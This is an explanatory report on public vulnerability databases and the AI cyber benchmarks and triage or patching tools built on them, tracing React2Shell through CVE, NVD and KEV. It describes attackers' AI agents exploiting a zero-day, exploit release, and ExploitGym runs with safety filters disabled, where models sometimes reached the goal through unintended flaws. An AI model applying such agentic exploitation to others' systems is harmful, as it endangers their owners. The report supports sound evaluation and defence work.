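# Public vulnerability databases and information-sharing bodies that AI defence and AI cyber evaluation depend on

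## The shared resources and the path of a vulnerability record

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, for instance to run commands on someone else's server. Researchers, companies and hobbyists publish tens of thousands of them a year. One count for 2025 was 48,185, and another for 2026 had reached 81,927 by 20 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *CVE*. No defender can follow them all alone, so companies, governments and volunteers share a small set of databases and warning bodies, most of them free to use. The central one is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed flaw one number. Other organisations build on it with lists that add a severity score, the type of weakness, the products affected, or a note that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

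AI developers and evaluators are now heavy users of these databases. Companies build AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps, to find and repair flaws. Evaluators measure how well AI models can hack by testing them on known flaws from the databases. Gaps and errors in the databases affect both groups.

Before the catalogue opened in 1999, each maker of security tools had its own names for flaws, so comparing the output of two tools was slow manual work. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, started the catalogue as a research project and wrote all 321 of the first year's records itself, according to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). Many more groups now share the work. React2Shell, a flaw that surfaced in late 2025, passed through most of them in under two weeks.

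### From report to record

Meta created React, a code library for building websites. Its Server Components feature moves some of the work from the visitor's browser to the server, which has to rebuild ("deserialise") the data that arrives with each request. Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, found that a specially written request could make the server run the sender's own code, even if the sender had not logged in. He reported this on 29 November 2025 through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's staff confirmed the flaw the next day, according to React (2025). The developers had a fix on 1 December, spent two days testing it with hosting companies and other projects, and published the fix and the flaw together on 3 December. Finders and vendors usually try to have a fix ready before they publish a flaw, because news of a flaw without a fix helps attackers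 most.

People who find vulnerabilities don't have to be experts. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes spending six hours with two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations. The security firm Patchstack validated his report a day later, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2026-124251. Some flaws are found without anyone reading the code. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google runs for open-source projects, feeds programs huge numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes, then keeps the input that caused the crash. It has therefore also become an archive of reproducible bugs.

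The number comes from a CVE numbering authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers and publish the records. Meta is a CNA for its own products, as are Microsoft and Google for theirs. Some national emergency response teams are also CNAs, and Rijo puts the total at more than 530 in August 2026. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), the CNA whose remit best fits the flaw, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If it declines, or stays silent for 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, pass the job to someone else. MITRE is the CNA of last resort for makers that are not CNAs, and it accepts requests directly from the finder when the maker refuses to ask or does not answer.

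Once an authority has made a flaw public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record need only include one affected product, the type of flaw, a prose description and one public reference. A severity score is optional. Meta supplied more than required. Its record, which the European database GCVE (2025) reproduces in full, lists three React packages with the affected versions of each, classes the flaw as unsafe deserialisation and scores its severity 10 out of 10. Meta had reserved the number CVE-2025-55182 on 8 August, almost four months before Davidson's report, and assigned it to the flaw he reported on 2 December.

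Numbering authorities do this work at their own expense. By the CVE Program's count, volunteer authorities produced none of the records in 2016 and 84 per cent of those published in the first nine months of 2024. In return, a company with this status writes the records for flaws in its own products and decides, within the rules, when they appear. MITRE still runs the central systems through an institute that it operates for the Department of Homeland Security (MITRE, *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of that department, provides the money. When the contract nearly lapsed in April 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found an award of about $40 million for the previous year in federal spending data.

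### Severity, weakness class and product names

Meta's record was published at 15:40 UTC on 3 December, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had a copy 35 minutes later. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the NVD through its Computer Security Division with federal funding. NVD analysts add data to each CVE record, a process called enrichment, and NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes the steps in order. An analyst labels the references, searches the web for other public information, picks a weakness class, assigns a severity score if nobody has yet given a sound one, and lists the affected products in a machine-readable format. A second analyst checks the result. Since April 2026, NIST has promptly enriched only the records that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026).

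The weakness class comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of the types of mistake that programmers make. React2Shell belongs to CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", as do flaws in many unrelated programs. Researchers can use the class to count how often a mistake occurs or to pick out training examples of it.

The field rates severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains. Under version 3.1 the scorer answers eight questions. Four cover whether the attack works over a network, how difficult it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to be tricked into helping. The fifth is whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component, and the other three are how badly the attack harms the system's secrecy, integrity and availability.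 React2Shell got the worst possible answer to all eight, which gave it 3.9 for ease of exploitation and 6.0 for impact. Because the damage can spread, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, which comes to about 10.7, and then caps the score at 10. The calculation does not include how likely anyone is to attempt the attack.

A scanner cannot work from a prose description, so it needs a software identifier, which is a standard machine-readable name. The NVD uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) names, which combine vendor, product and version. NIST keeps the authoritative dictionary of these names. Meta had named three specialised server packages, but the NVD's analysts made a broader entry, with "facebook", "react" and four version numbers. React's developers stress that sites whose React code does not use a server are not affected by the vulnerability, so a tool that relied on the CPE name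 alone would raise false alarms for those sites.

The NVD analysts also added Next.js, a popular framework for building sites that contains React's code, which Meta had not listed. The NVD entry gives its vulnerable versions by range, for example from 15.0.0 up to but not including 15.0.5. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) explains that many tools that check dependencies missed the flaw in Next.js because its makers copy React into their product instead of declaring it as a dependency. Next.js was given a second number, CVE-2025-66478, so that those tools would detect the flaw. Under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code share one number, so the second was rejected as a duplicate. The rule is sound for counting flaws, but here it hindered people trying to find the flaw on their own machines.

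Package URLs are a newer kind of identifier that names an open-source package by the registry that distributes it. Numbering authorities have been able to put them in CVE records since 29 October 2025, according to Rijo.

### Flaws that attackers already use

CISA keeps a separate list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, of flaws that attackers have exploited. It added React2Shell on 5 December 2025, two days after disclosure, and gave federal agencies until 12 December to deal with it. CISA also adds its own section to CVE records, without changing the numbering authority's fields. For React2Shell, it recorded that exploitation was active, that attackers could automate it, and that the technical impact was total.

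On 21 October 2026 the KEV catalogue held 1,754 entries by Rijo's count, less than 0.6 per cent of the more than 300,000 in the CVE catalogue. Its small size is much of its value to a security team that lacks the time to fix every flaw. A June 2026 directive requires US federal civilian agencies to consider whether a flaw is in KEV when they rank their patches, along with how exposed the system is, how easily attackers can automate the exploit and how much damage it does.

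But a flaw gets on the list only after somebody has noticed the attack and reported it. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attacker, linked by Amazon to China, who set AI agents on a list of university servers in East Asia on 8 September 2026. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, and went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. Amazon came across the attacker's unprotected server two days into the campaign and published its findings on 20 November. CISA listed the flaw on 23 November, more than ten weeks after the attack, with a three-day deadline for agencies.

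The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), another FIRST project, can cover some of that blind spot. It is a model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*. On 3 June 2026 it put React2Shell at 0.82, higher than about 99 per cent of the flaws it scores. React2Shell was already known to be dangerous by then, so the forecast is more useful for the hundreds of thousands of flaws with no reported attack.

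### Scanners, exploits and warnings

A vulnerability scanner either compares a list of installed software with the databases or probes a machine over the network to see whether it reacts as a vulnerable one would. The security company Rapid7 had a tentative check for React2Shell in its commercial scanners on 4 December and a firmer one the next day, according to its *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Most of the data behind such commercial products is public.

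Developers of open-source software often get their warnings from the GitHub Advisory Database, which collects entries from the NVD, the advisory databases of several programming languages and volunteers. Its React2Shell entry dates from 19:07 UTC on 3 December, three and a half hours after Meta's record, according to a copy in CIRCL's *GHSA-fv66-9v8q-g76r* (2025). Once GitHub staff have reviewed an advisory, the company's Dependabot service can alert every developer whose project uses the affected package. Unreviewed advisories go into the database automatically. GitHub publishes all its advisories in the format of Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV), a Google-run database that pools advisories from many open-source communities and ties each one to exact package versions.

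Meanwhile other people were writing exploits. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability, while a proof of concept only shows that the flaw is real. Within twelve hours of the disclosure Davidson was warning about fake proofs of concept, which worked only if a site's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions. He worried that a defender who tried one and saw it fail would conclude that the server was safe. A working exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after the disclosure, and Davidson released his own some hours later. By 5 December there was also a module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit that packages exploits for testers. On 8 December Rapid7 reported that its decoy servers were receiving attacks that used the same technique as the first public exploit, and that some of these attacks tried to install remote-control software.

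Defenders can run a published exploit to check that a patch holds, but attackers can also change its payload and use it against other people's systems. The Exploit Database (Exploit-DB), a free public archive that the security training company OffSec maintains, has collected such code for many years.

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), in which the members of one industry or tier of government exchange reports of threats, also distribute warnings by sector. MS-ISAC, the centre for US state and local governments, issued an advisory on 5 December. *A Vulnerability in React Server Component (RSC)* (2025) added a list of recommended safeguards and a rating by type of organisation, high for large and medium governments and medium for small ones. RH-ISAC's *High Severity Vulnerabilities in React and Next.js Allow Unauthenticated RCE* warned retailers and hotels that 39 per cent of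 cloud environments reportedly had publicly exposed Next.js installations.

The last step, installing the fix, falls to whoever runs the affected website. For the React vulnerability, site operators had to upgrade to version 19.0.1, 19.1.2 or 19.2.1 themselves, because nobody earlier in the chain could do it for them.

| Resource | What it provides | Who runs it | Who pays | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
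| CVE catalogue | One number and a basic record per flaw | MITRE, with the numbering authorities | CISA; the authorities cover their own costs | Almost every other resource here, and scanner makers |
| NVD | Severity scores, weakness classes, CPE names | NIST | US federal budget | Scanner makers, security teams, researchers |
| CWE | List of weakness types | MITRE | CISA | Numbering authorities, NVD analysts, tool makers |
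| CVSS and EPSS | Severity scale; forecast of exploitation | FIRST | FIRST's members and sponsors | Security teams deciding what to patch |
| KEV catalogue | Flaws that attackers have used | CISA | US federal budget | Federal agencies, companies |
| OSV | Open-source flaws by exact package version | Google | Google | Open-source developers, tool makers |
| GitHub Advisory Database | Advisories and the data for Dependabot alerts | GitHub | GitHub (owned by Microsoft) | Software developers |
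| OSS-Fuzz | Automated bug finding; reproducible crashes | Google | Google | Open-source maintainers, researchers |
| Exploit-DB | Archive of exploit code | OffSec | OffSec | Security testers, researchers |
| ISACs | Warnings and exchange within a sector | Mostly non-profit bodies, one per sector | Mostly members' fees | Members |

### Public goods and free-riding

Most of the entries in the table are public goods in the economist's sense, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who do not pay. The CVE catalogue meets the first condition almost perfectly, because a record stays just as useful however many people read it. Whether it meets the second is partly a matter of choice. MITRE could in principle charge for access, but copies already exist all over the internet, and a paywall would damage the product because a shared number is useful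 only if everybody uses it. In KrebsOnSecurity's report, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, compared the catalogue to the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use. That system would not help readers much either if only subscribers knew it.

Goods of this kind tend to get less money than they are worth to their users. Suppose a catalogue costs $40 million a year, roughly the size of the CVE award, and saves each of 10,000 organisations $20,000 a year in staff time. (The number of users and the saving are invented.) The total saving is $200 million, five times the cost. No organisation would pay $40 million to save $20,000, but if they split the bill, each would pay $4,000 and come out $16,000 ahead. Yet each organisation does better by keeping its $4,000, whatever the others do. If the others all pay, the catalogue will run on practically the same budget without its share, and if they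 don't, its $4,000 buys nothing. If all 10,000 reason this way, the catalogue closes and each is $16,000 worse off than if they had all paid.

The same logic applies to improvements. Suppose another dollar spent on checking records would save users five dollars in total. A single user's share of that saving is a twentieth of a cent, so even a fairly generous user will stop giving long before the extra work stops being worthwhile. Such a resource may survive for decades and still be chronically short of staff.

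Some of these resources exist without any tax money because their users differ greatly in size. If one company among the 10,000 stood to save $50 million, it would pay the whole $40 million itself and let the others benefit for free. Google probably supports OSS-Fuzz and OSV for a similar reason, since its own products contain a great deal of open-source code. GitHub likewise has an interest in the safety of the code its customers store there. But such a sponsor pays only for as much work as suits its own business, and it can stop when its business changes. ISACs instead reserve some of their information for members, which lets them charge fees but leaves organisations that cannot afford them without that information.

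The CVE Foundation (2025), a non-profit that grew out of the CVE programme's own board, says the US government has been the catalogue's only funder since the programme began, first through the National Security Agency and NIST and now through CISA. CISA has defended public funding by comparing the programme to cars, aviation and medicines, where the government is also responsible for safety, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025).

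Tax funding gets round the problem of the 10,000 organisations, but a similar problem arises among countries. The numbering authorities come from 40 countries and the users from almost every country, but American taxpayers cover the central budget. A US official weighing that budget has little reason to consider what the catalogue is worth to a hospital in Portugal. Records are free to read, but writing and checking them takes people's time, so the cost rises as people and their AI tools discover more flaws, while the US remains the only government paying it.

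## How AI evaluations and AI defenders use these resources

Old software flaws are convenient tests of how well an AI model can hack because the evaluator knows the answer, the developers have already fixed the software, and public archives hold thousands of examples. CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of 1,507 such flaws in 188 open-source projects. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built it from two existing archives.

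### From crash to test

The first archive, OSS-Fuzz, compiles a project's code with a sanitizer and then feeds the program malformed inputs. The sanitizer adds checks that stop the program and print a report when it does something unsafe with memory, such as reading past the end of a buffer. When an input triggers a check, OSS-Fuzz reports the crash to the developers and retries the input on later versions, usually once a day. Once the input no longer causes a crash, OSS-Fuzz marks the flaw as fixed. So for each fixed flaw, the archive has an input that triggers it, a version of the program that crashes and a later version that doesn't.

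Getting the old versions to run again is the hard part. ImageMagick, an image editor, relies on 15 separately maintained components, and an old copy usually won't compile with today's versions of them. The second archive, the Atlas of Reproducible Vulnerabilities for Open-Source Software (ARVO), deals with this. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that restores every component to the version current at the time, replaces dead download addresses, and compiles both the vulnerable and the repaired program. The software then runs the stored input on each and keeps the pair only if the vulnerable program crashes and the repaired one does not. Anyone can download the pair as container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

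ARVO also looks for the exact change that repaired the flaw. OSS-Fuzz checks only periodically, so it can give just a range of commits (saved sets of changes) that contains the repair. For one ImageMagick flaw, the range was 14 commits touching 83 files, and the last commit, where OSS-Fuzz detected the repair, only updated the change log. ARVO can compile the program as it stood after any commit, so it tests one in the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the repair, and repeats.

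CyberGym takes 1,368 of its tasks from ARVO, and the Berkeley team collected 139 newer ones. The team used GPT-4.1, a language model, to write a description of each flaw from the developer's note on the commit that fixed it. It dropped flaws whose note had too little detail or covered several fixes, reran the stored inputs, and removed near-duplicates. A human check of 300 of the filter's judgements found that it had a precision of 96 per cent. The median description is 24 words long, and the median project has about 387,000 lines of code.

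In the main version of the test, an agent gets the description, the code from before the repair, and a running copy of the program. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can submit an attempt, read the program's output, and try again. An attempt succeeds if the sanitizer stops the old version but not the repaired one. Without the second condition, an agent could score by triggering any bug in the program, and large C programs have many. In one successful run, the description named the function that reads a certain image format. The agent searched the code for that name, found a sample image among the project's test files, altered it, and triggered the right crash by its ninth step.

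CyberGym tasks can also be set with more or less help. Without any description, GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in only 3.5 per cent of tasks. It did much better than in the main version when it also got the original crash report, and better still with the developers' fix. The descriptions, which help considerably, come from the developers' notes, not from CVE or NVD records. Only 221 of the 6,138 flaws in ARVO are linked to a CVE number. Losing the CVE catalogue would therefore barely affect CyberGym, but the end of OSS-Fuzz would cut off its supply of new tasks.

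The scoring rule is reliable only if the repair worked, and sometimes it did not. Across all the runs, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed versions that were supposed to be repaired. The team traced some of these crashes to 18 incomplete repairs, and replaced the "repaired" version in those tasks with a later one that was fully repaired. Others came from nine previously unreported flaws, which had been in the code for 969 days on average.

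### What the other benchmarks take

CyberGym's tasks end once an agent has triggered a crash. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), asks an agent to find a flaw without any description, write an input that triggers it, and repair it without breaking anything else. The tasks again come from OSS-Fuzz, some of them by way of ARVO and CyberGym. The team dropped about half the candidates because the developers' notes were vague or mixed several repairs, which left around 1,400. Another 200 or so would not rebuild or crash as expected. For the rest, an AI agent had to find and run the project's own tests, which cut the list to about 800, and a human expert then rejected 26 per cent of those. That left 615 tasks, and the same process has since raised the number to 920.

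Newer models do well on this benchmark. With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 found and repaired a flaw in 65.9 per cent of the 920 tasks, but in 22.2 per cent its repair also stopped the crash that OSS-Fuzz had recorded. In its other successes, it repaired a different flaw in the same program, which the team counts because a defender would want that flaw fixed too. The benchmark uses the archive mainly as a source of programs known to contain at least one flaw, so it depends less than CyberGym does on each archived answer being right.

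*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the attacker's next step, turning a crash into control of the machine. Its 898 tasks come from three kinds of software. The 520 flaws in ordinary user programs come from CyberGym and OSV. OSV entries don't include crashing inputs, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write them and checked them by hand. Another 185 flaws come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Some were reported by ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system, and others by people. ClusterFuzz's crashing inputs are private, so the team recovered equivalents from the tests that developers had published with each repair.

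The last 193 are flaws in the Linux kernel. They come from syzbot, which fuzzes the kernel continuously, and from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects working kernel exploits. For the kernelCTF entries, the team cut each full exploit down to the part that triggers the flaw and removed the exploit details from the description, so that the task would not contain its own answer.

An ExploitGym agent gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers a crash. To succeed, it must run its own commands with privileges it should not have, which it proves by reading a secret value it could not otherwise reach. A second AI agent reads the record of the run to check whether the first used the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview read the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them.

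CVE-Bench is much smaller and depends far more on government data. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from the NVD, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, in free web applications and with a CVSS score of at least 9.0. In one version of each task the agent gets the NVD's description as a hint, and in the other it gets no information about the flaw. The NVD does not supply software that runs, so the team had to set up each application and write a working exploit for it, which took between 5 and 24 hours per flaw. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later audit found problems with the validity of the original grading, and versions 2.0 and 2.1.0 changed the checks.

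| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the flaws come from | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | OSS-Fuzz, mostly through ARVO | Description, code | A crash in the old version only |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | OSS-Fuzz, partly through ARVO and CyberGym | Code and build tools | A crash, a repair that stops it, and passing tests |
| ExploitGym | 898 | CyberGym and OSV (520), Chromium's issue tracker (185), kernelCTF and syzbot (193) | Crashing input, description, code | Control of the program or system through the given flaw |
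| CVE-Bench | 40 | NVD | A running web application, with or without the NVD description | Any of eight kinds of harm to the application |

Repeating CVE-Bench's method on this year's vulnerabilities would probably be harder, because NIST now adds severity scores promptly only to the records it prioritizes. The weakness of the three larger benchmarks is that nearly all their tasks trace back to services that Google runs (OSS-Fuzz, OSV, ClusterFuzz, kernelCTF and syzbot).

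### Who keeps the archives working

ARVO appears to need little upkeep. In eight years of OSS-Fuzz history, Mei and colleagues found only 53 missing downloads that mattered, and since many projects share them, finding replacements takes a few hours a season. In a typical case, PCRE, a widely used text-search library, moved its code to GitHub, and every build script that pointed to the old address stopped working.

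The larger disruption came when OSS-Fuzz moved its issue tracker to a new system and ARVO had to rebuild its entire dataset. A full rebuild takes about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores. At the time of the 2026 paper the work was unfinished, and Mei and colleagues had reproduced 6,138 of 8,921 eligible flaws, or 69 per cent. In a random sample of 100 flaws run to completion, ARVO reproduced 81 and OSS-Fuzz's own tool reproduced 37. OSS-Fuzz's tool did reasonably well on programs with a single component but failed on all 24 that had five or more.

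Shi and colleagues say that ARVO does not regularly take in new flaws, so their software can also build tasks directly from OSS-Fuzz. Mei and colleagues describe ARVO as a dataset that updates automatically and has grown in step with OSS-Fuzz. Both accounts could be accurate, because a program that can add new flaws to a dataset automatically still needs somebody to run it and pay for the server, and a team in the middle of a rebuild is unlikely to do that regularly. An archive that falls behind is a particular problem for AI tests, because a model may have seen the answers to older flaws in training.

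Research grants provide most of ARVO's funding. The ARVO paper acknowledges the US National Science Foundation, several parts of the US Department of Defense, including the research agency DARPA, and the Australian government. These grants pay for new research and then end, while an archive needs a little work every year for as long as people use it. Google has now merged ARVO's reproduction tool into OSS-Fuzz, which should make the upkeep more secure but also increases reliance on Google. Mei and colleagues would like OSS-Fuzz to save the whole build environment of each flaw when it finds it, which would make ARVO unnecessary.

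Errors in OSS-Fuzz also carry over into the resources built on it. Mei and colleagues reran 10,440 of its records and found that 1,519 were wrong. Some crashes did not happen reliably. In other cases, OSS-Fuzz had credited the wrong change with the repair, or the flaw was still there. For example, OSS-Fuzz marked a flaw in libheif, an image library, as fixed by a commit that only edited the project's README file. The real repair came almost two years later, and the input that triggered the flaw was public in the meantime. More than 300 supposedly repaired flaws still crashed the newest version of the affected program, and the team reported them to Google.

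ARVO's team checked 300 cases by hand and estimates that it identifies the correct fix 89.4 per cent of the time. Most of the errors are changes that stopped the crash without removing the flaw, such as a change to the test program that OSS-Fuzz uses. When ARVO is wrong, a benchmark that takes its descriptions from the notes on the fix would give the agent a description of the wrong change, unless a later filter caught the mismatch.

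### From a score to a release decision

AI companies run benchmarks like these on new models and publish many of the scores in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. CyberGym scores appear in system cards for Anthropic's Claude and for the Chinese models Kimi and GLM. Anthropic also has a safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities would call for stronger safeguards or limits on release. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds in such frameworks as of January 2026.

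OpenAI's framework rated a model "High" risk if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Google DeepMind's was the ability to give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Meta started from outcomes, such as the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders could patch them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not set a threshold.

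OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave no benchmark score as the cut-off for their thresholds, so each company has to judge what a score means. OpenAI's second route to "High" is the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym each test only part of it. CyberGym describes the flaw to the model, which leaves out most of the discovery, and ends before exploitation. CyberGym-E2E covers discovery but ends with a repair. ExploitGym covers exploitation but supplies the crash, and its main results come from runs with standard defences switched off. When the team reran the successes with those defences on, Claude Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. A company could reasonably conclude from these results either that a model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, and an outsider with the same scores could not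 easily show that the company was wrong.

The scores also vary considerably with the test conditions. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 37.9 per cent of tasks with a $10 limit and in 62.6 per cent without it. On a 300-task sample of CyberGym, GPT-5 went from 7.7 to 22.0 per cent when it was allowed to reason at length. ExploitGym gave Claude Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two, and the model was still finding new exploits near the end. A low score can therefore result from tight limits on money, time or reasoning. Scores can also be too high because the model remembered the answer, a serious problem discussed later. For a release decision, underestimating a model is the more dangerous error, since the company may release it with too few safeguards.

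Jackson and colleagues think the thresholds are too loosely based on evidence and that many rely too heavily on benchmarks. They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to combine benchmark results with evidence about attackers, targets and likely damage. A new benchmark score would change the risk estimate by a stated amount. Their worked example is phishing, so the method remains untried on vulnerability benchmarks.

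AI developers can release a model with different restrictions for different users. OpenAI and Anthropic both give approved security researchers less restricted access, and most of the ExploitGym results come from these programmes. When the team turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task, and in 88.2 per cent of tasks the filters stopped it before it used any tools. Defenders without special access therefore have a much weaker tool for checking how serious a flaw is, which is one drawback of this kind of safeguard.

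Government testers are still working out their methods. The UK AI Security Institute led the cyber part of a joint exercise with counterparts from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the aim was to learn how to test agents, and that the models' abilities were secondary. The cyber part includes extra analysis of the effect of prompt wording and of bugs in the virtual machines used for the tests, both of which bear on the problem of scores changing with test conditions. Countries agreed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to work towards common thresholds for severe risk, but as Jackson and colleagues note, nobody has published a set that everyone accepts.

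### What AI triage tools read

Defenders use AI tools with this data mainly for triage, which means deciding which flaws to deal with first, and patching, which means writing the repair. A triage agent first uses the software identifiers to find which CVE records apply to the machines it looks after. It then reads the description, the CVSS score and the weakness class, and checks the KEV catalogue and the EPSS forecast. For React2Shell, all of this information supported the same priority, but often it conflicts.

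*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites studies that found CVSS scores inconsistent and a poor guide to which flaws attackers use. CISA's KEV list records actual attacks, but the security company VulnCheck keeps a wider list that had 4,599 entries, more than two and a half times as many. An agent that assumes unlisted flaws are not under attack would therefore reach different answers depending on which list it uses.

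According to *FORGE* (2026), EPSS bases its forecast on the age of the record, the vendor, the CWE type, the number of references, data from partners, and whether exploit code exists, though it does not check that the code works. A record without a weakness class or with few references therefore also gives EPSS less information. *FORGE* cites studies in which EPSS scores were often low or missing when serious flaws entered the KEV catalogue, which is when defenders most needed the forecast.

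*FORGE* reports discouraging evidence on whether language models can fill the gaps by judgement. In one study, models answered the questions in a decision scheme called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, such as whether exploitation is under way and whether attackers could automate it. The models consistently overestimated the danger and agreed poorly with experts. A tool that calls most flaws urgent does little to help a security team decide which to fix first. CISA publishes its own answers for some flaws, including React2Shell, and a triage agent is likely to do better by reading those than by answering the questions itself.

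### What AI patching tools read

A patching agent works on one flaw at a time and needs detailed information about it. In *AgenticRepair* (2026), each agent received a description of the flaw, the sanitizer's report, the chain of function calls that led to the crash, and the vulnerable version of the code. The CVE record supplies only the description, and the rest comes from the bug archives.

Past vulnerability records can also guide new repairs. *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes KeaRepair, a patching agent that first processes old flaws in bulk. For each one, a language model receives the CVE description and the code before and after the repair, then records the cause, the behaviour that made the code vulnerable and the developers' fix. When KeaRepair meets a new flaw, it looks up old ones with a similar cause and uses them as examples.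 Paired with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it repaired 46 of 55 flaws in C and C++ programs at about $0.30 each, including nine that the best rival system could not repair. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't measure how much the CVE descriptions contributed.

*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how much the data helps. It tested ten language models on 230 flaws from the NVD, in programs written in Go, JavaScript and Python, and showed them the vulnerable code. In the standard condition, the models also got each flaw's CVE and CWE details and one example of an older repair from the same weakness class and language. The models repaired 41 flaws on average with this material and 25 without it. Each model repaired between 12 and 23 fewer flaws without it.

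The results varied much more for agents, which can explore the code and run commands. All three used Gemini 2.5 Pro. SWE-Agent dropped from 53 repairs to 30, Claude Code from 43 to 37, and OpenHands only from 49 to 48. SWE-Agent's drop suggests that agents can't always find the information in the record for themselves. Each system had one try per flaw, so some of the difference may be chance. The experiment also removed the older repair along with the CVE and CWE details, so it can't show how much of the loss came from removing the record itself. The models are from 2025, and stronger ones may need less help.

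Even so, the experiment shows how a wrong weakness class could do harm. The class decides which older repair the model sees, so a mislabelled flaw would come with a misleading example. Wei and colleagues did not test wrong labels, but they did test wrong locations, with three models. On average, the models repaired 54.3 flaws when shown the exact lines that needed changing. When pointed to the wrong lines they repaired 42.7, fewer than the 46.3 they repaired without a hint.

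Being able to check their work helped the models most. When Wei and colleagues let them see the results of the security and functionality tests and try again, for up to five rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro's repairs rose from 52 to 122 and OpenHands's from 49 to 129. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the same tests provided the feedback and decided the score. But results from CyberGym-E2E also suggest that checking helps. In its repair-only version, the agents got the crash report and an input that triggers the flaw, and GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1 per cent of the flaws. *PatchBench* (2026) reports a higher figure, 97.3 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Sol on another benchmark, SEC-bench, but warns that the model may have remembered the developers' repairs, and that a patch can stop one known crash and leave the flaw in place.

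Most published flaws have no such test. Wei and colleagues started with 1,000 CVE records and found public proofs of concept for 442 of them. They got 192 of these to work, allowing two hours for each, and wrote working ones for 38 of the remaining 558. For the other 770, an agent would have to work from the record and the code, with no ready-made way to tell whether its patch had fixed the flaw.

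## Funding and control of the CVE catalogue

CISA pays MITRE under a contract to run the CVE catalogue, and a board of volunteers gives advice. The numbering authorities write most of the records but depend on MITRE's central systems to publish them.

The board has 21 full members and three liaisons, according to a post by Tod Beardsley for his current employer, the security company runZero (2026). Beardsley joined the board in 2017 and used to work at CISA. He writes that many members work for US software companies, a few come from open-source projects or other countries, and none represents a foreign government. CISA holds three of the 24 seats and has no power to fill the others, but Beardsley thinks it has outsized influence because it pays for everything.

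*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Cynthia Brumfield, CSO, 2026) reports that MITRE has the final say over how the programme runs. One board member has asked at several meetings to see MITRE's contract with CISA, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A freedom-of-information request for it had also gone unanswered. The board therefore can't check whether MITRE is doing what CISA pays it to do. Beardsley writes that he is "desperate" for the authority to make the operator update its website and to demand better descriptions and machine-readable data.

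### The April 2025 scare

On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that government funding for the CVE catalogue would run out the next day. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice-president, had warned the CVE board in a letter, a screenshot of which appeared on LinkedIn. He expected a lapse to damage national vulnerability databases, security products, incident response and critical infrastructure.

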